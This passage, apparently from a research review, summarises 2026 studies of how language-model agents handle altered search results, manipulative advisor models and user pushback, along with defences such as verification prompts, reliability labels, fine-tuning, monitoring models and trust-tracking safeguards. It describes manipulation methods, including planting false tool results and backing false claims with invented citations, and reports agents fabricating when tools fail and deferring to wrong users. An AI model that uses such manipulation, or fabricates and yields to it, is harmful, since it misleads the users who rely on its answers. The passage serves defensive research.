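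Whether the instruction to compare is worthwhile depends on how common false results are. On questions where agents received the false answer both with and without the instruction, it lowered adoption of that answer in search by 5.3 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, the instruction would do more good than harm only if more than 38% of search results were false. If one result in 1,000 is false, agents would lose hundreds of correct answers for every false answer they avoid.

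Verification might work better in practice than it did here. The program altered the results of every search, so an agent that searched again for independent evidence found the same false answer. A second summary was identical to the first, and the executor applied the same factor each time. An agent at the plant could instead open the manufacturer's data sheet, which the person who altered the report may not have changed.

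The figures for the third instruction don't show whether it achieved its purpose. An agent could adopt a false answer but also tell the user that the evidence conflicts. That answer would count as an adoption even though the user got a useful warning. The share of answers that disclosed the conflict would be a better measure.

**Reliability labels.** Yang and colleagues also attached labels to the false search results and told the agents to consider them. A "low" reliability label reduced adoption of these results only from 75.4% to 70.3%, and a "high" label left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, made a small difference. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no statistically clear effect. Only false results were labelled, so the experiment doesn't show how much correct information agents would reject if it were mislabelled "low".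 The provider would also need a way to tell which results deserve the label.

Further training helped little and sometimes made the models worse. Yang and colleagues trained three models on examples of search results, then tested them on new questions. Training on pairs of responses, with a preference for the one that resisted the false result, lowered adoption of false results in all three models. The largest reduction was 4.7 points, for Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy on correct results also fell by 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful runs lowered its accuracy by 11.0 points and raised adoption by 12.1. In a separate experiment, a smaller Gemma model was trained on another model's judgements of its answers. Its accuracy on correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly. The preference training used only 327 pairs, so training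 on far more data might give better results.

A second program can do the checking instead. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that agents recovered correctly more often and fabricated less when a monitoring model compared their work with the recorded tool outputs and told them what to correct. A simple alarm followed by a request to recheck is less promising. When Goel and colleagues used their probes to trigger such a request, it turned correct answers into wrong ones about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

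### Rejecting correct information

Models also reject correct tool results. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined mathematics problems that models had answered wrongly while using tools. In 40% to 60% of these problems, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. The sample overstates the problem because it leaves out cases where a model distrusted a tool and answered correctly. Still, the findings show that telling every model to be more sceptical would be a mistake.

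Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for the ability to accept good information and reject bad information. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the vigilance of six frontier models on 24 tasks, which involved finding a safe download, avoiding fraudulent sales listings and choosing a sound repair for a program. Without advice, the models solved 67% to 74% of the tasks. When a second model advised them at each step, harmful advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

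The agents could tell the two kinds of advice apart when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated harmful suggestions at −0.47 on average and helpful ones at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents were too trusting rather than unable to judge. That fits the results on conflicting personas, though here too, being asked may have led the agents to evaluate advice they would otherwise have just accepted.

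The researchers then added a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The warning raised success by 18.1 points when the advice was harmful and lowered it by 15.6 points when the advice was helpful. If all failures are equally bad, the warning improves results overall only when at least 46% of the advice is harmful. When one bad decision can lead to installing a virus, the warning would be justified at a lower percentage.

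A more elaborate safeguard splits the decision into three requests. One extracts the action the advisor recommends, another rates that action without access to the advisor's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The program keeps an estimate, λ, of the advisor's usefulness, which rises after good ratings and falls after bad ones. When the recommended action differs from the one chosen without advice, the program follows the advisor only if λ exceeds τ, the agent's estimated success rate on its own.

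This safeguard recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to harmful advice, but gave up 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from helpful advice. An agent that ignored all advice would have done about the same. This is because λ starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.5 + *v*²/4 after a first positive rating *v*. With τ at 0.7, the agent follows the advice only if that first rating is above 0.89, and helpful advice had an average rating of just 0.54. Two of the three kinds of task allowed only one decision, so the advisor had no chance to earn more trust in them.

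Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate good judgement from mere stubbornness. Simulated users challenged seven models on questions the models had answered correctly, and on others they had answered wrongly. Let *H* be the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, *F* the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong, and *z* the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

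discrimination *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A model with a high *d′* defers mainly when it should, like a better detector, whereas a high *c* acts like a stricter threshold, so the model rarely defers to anyone.

Basta and colleagues tested an instruction telling models to change an answer only after rechecking it or when given evidence they could check. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B gave way to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate for users who were right from 99% to 38%. By the formulas, *c* rose from about −2.1 to 0.8, while *d′* rose only from about 0.4 to 0.9. The starting *d′* is unreliable because both rates were close to 100%. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction made the model change its answers less often without improving its discrimination.

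Citing a source made five of the seven models more likely to defer to a claim, even though they couldn't look the source up, and made four of them worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. A saboteur could exploit this by backing a false sentence with an invented reference. More forceful wording had little effect.

The models did far better when the prompt contained a reliable sign of whom to trust. In a second experiment, they worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never changed an account without valid confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. Llama was one of the five, although it had given in to almost every user who disputed its answers. The software that delivers a document could add a similar message about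 whether the document's hash matches the stored one, so the model wouldn't have to judge by the text alone. Basta and colleagues didn't test such a message with documents.
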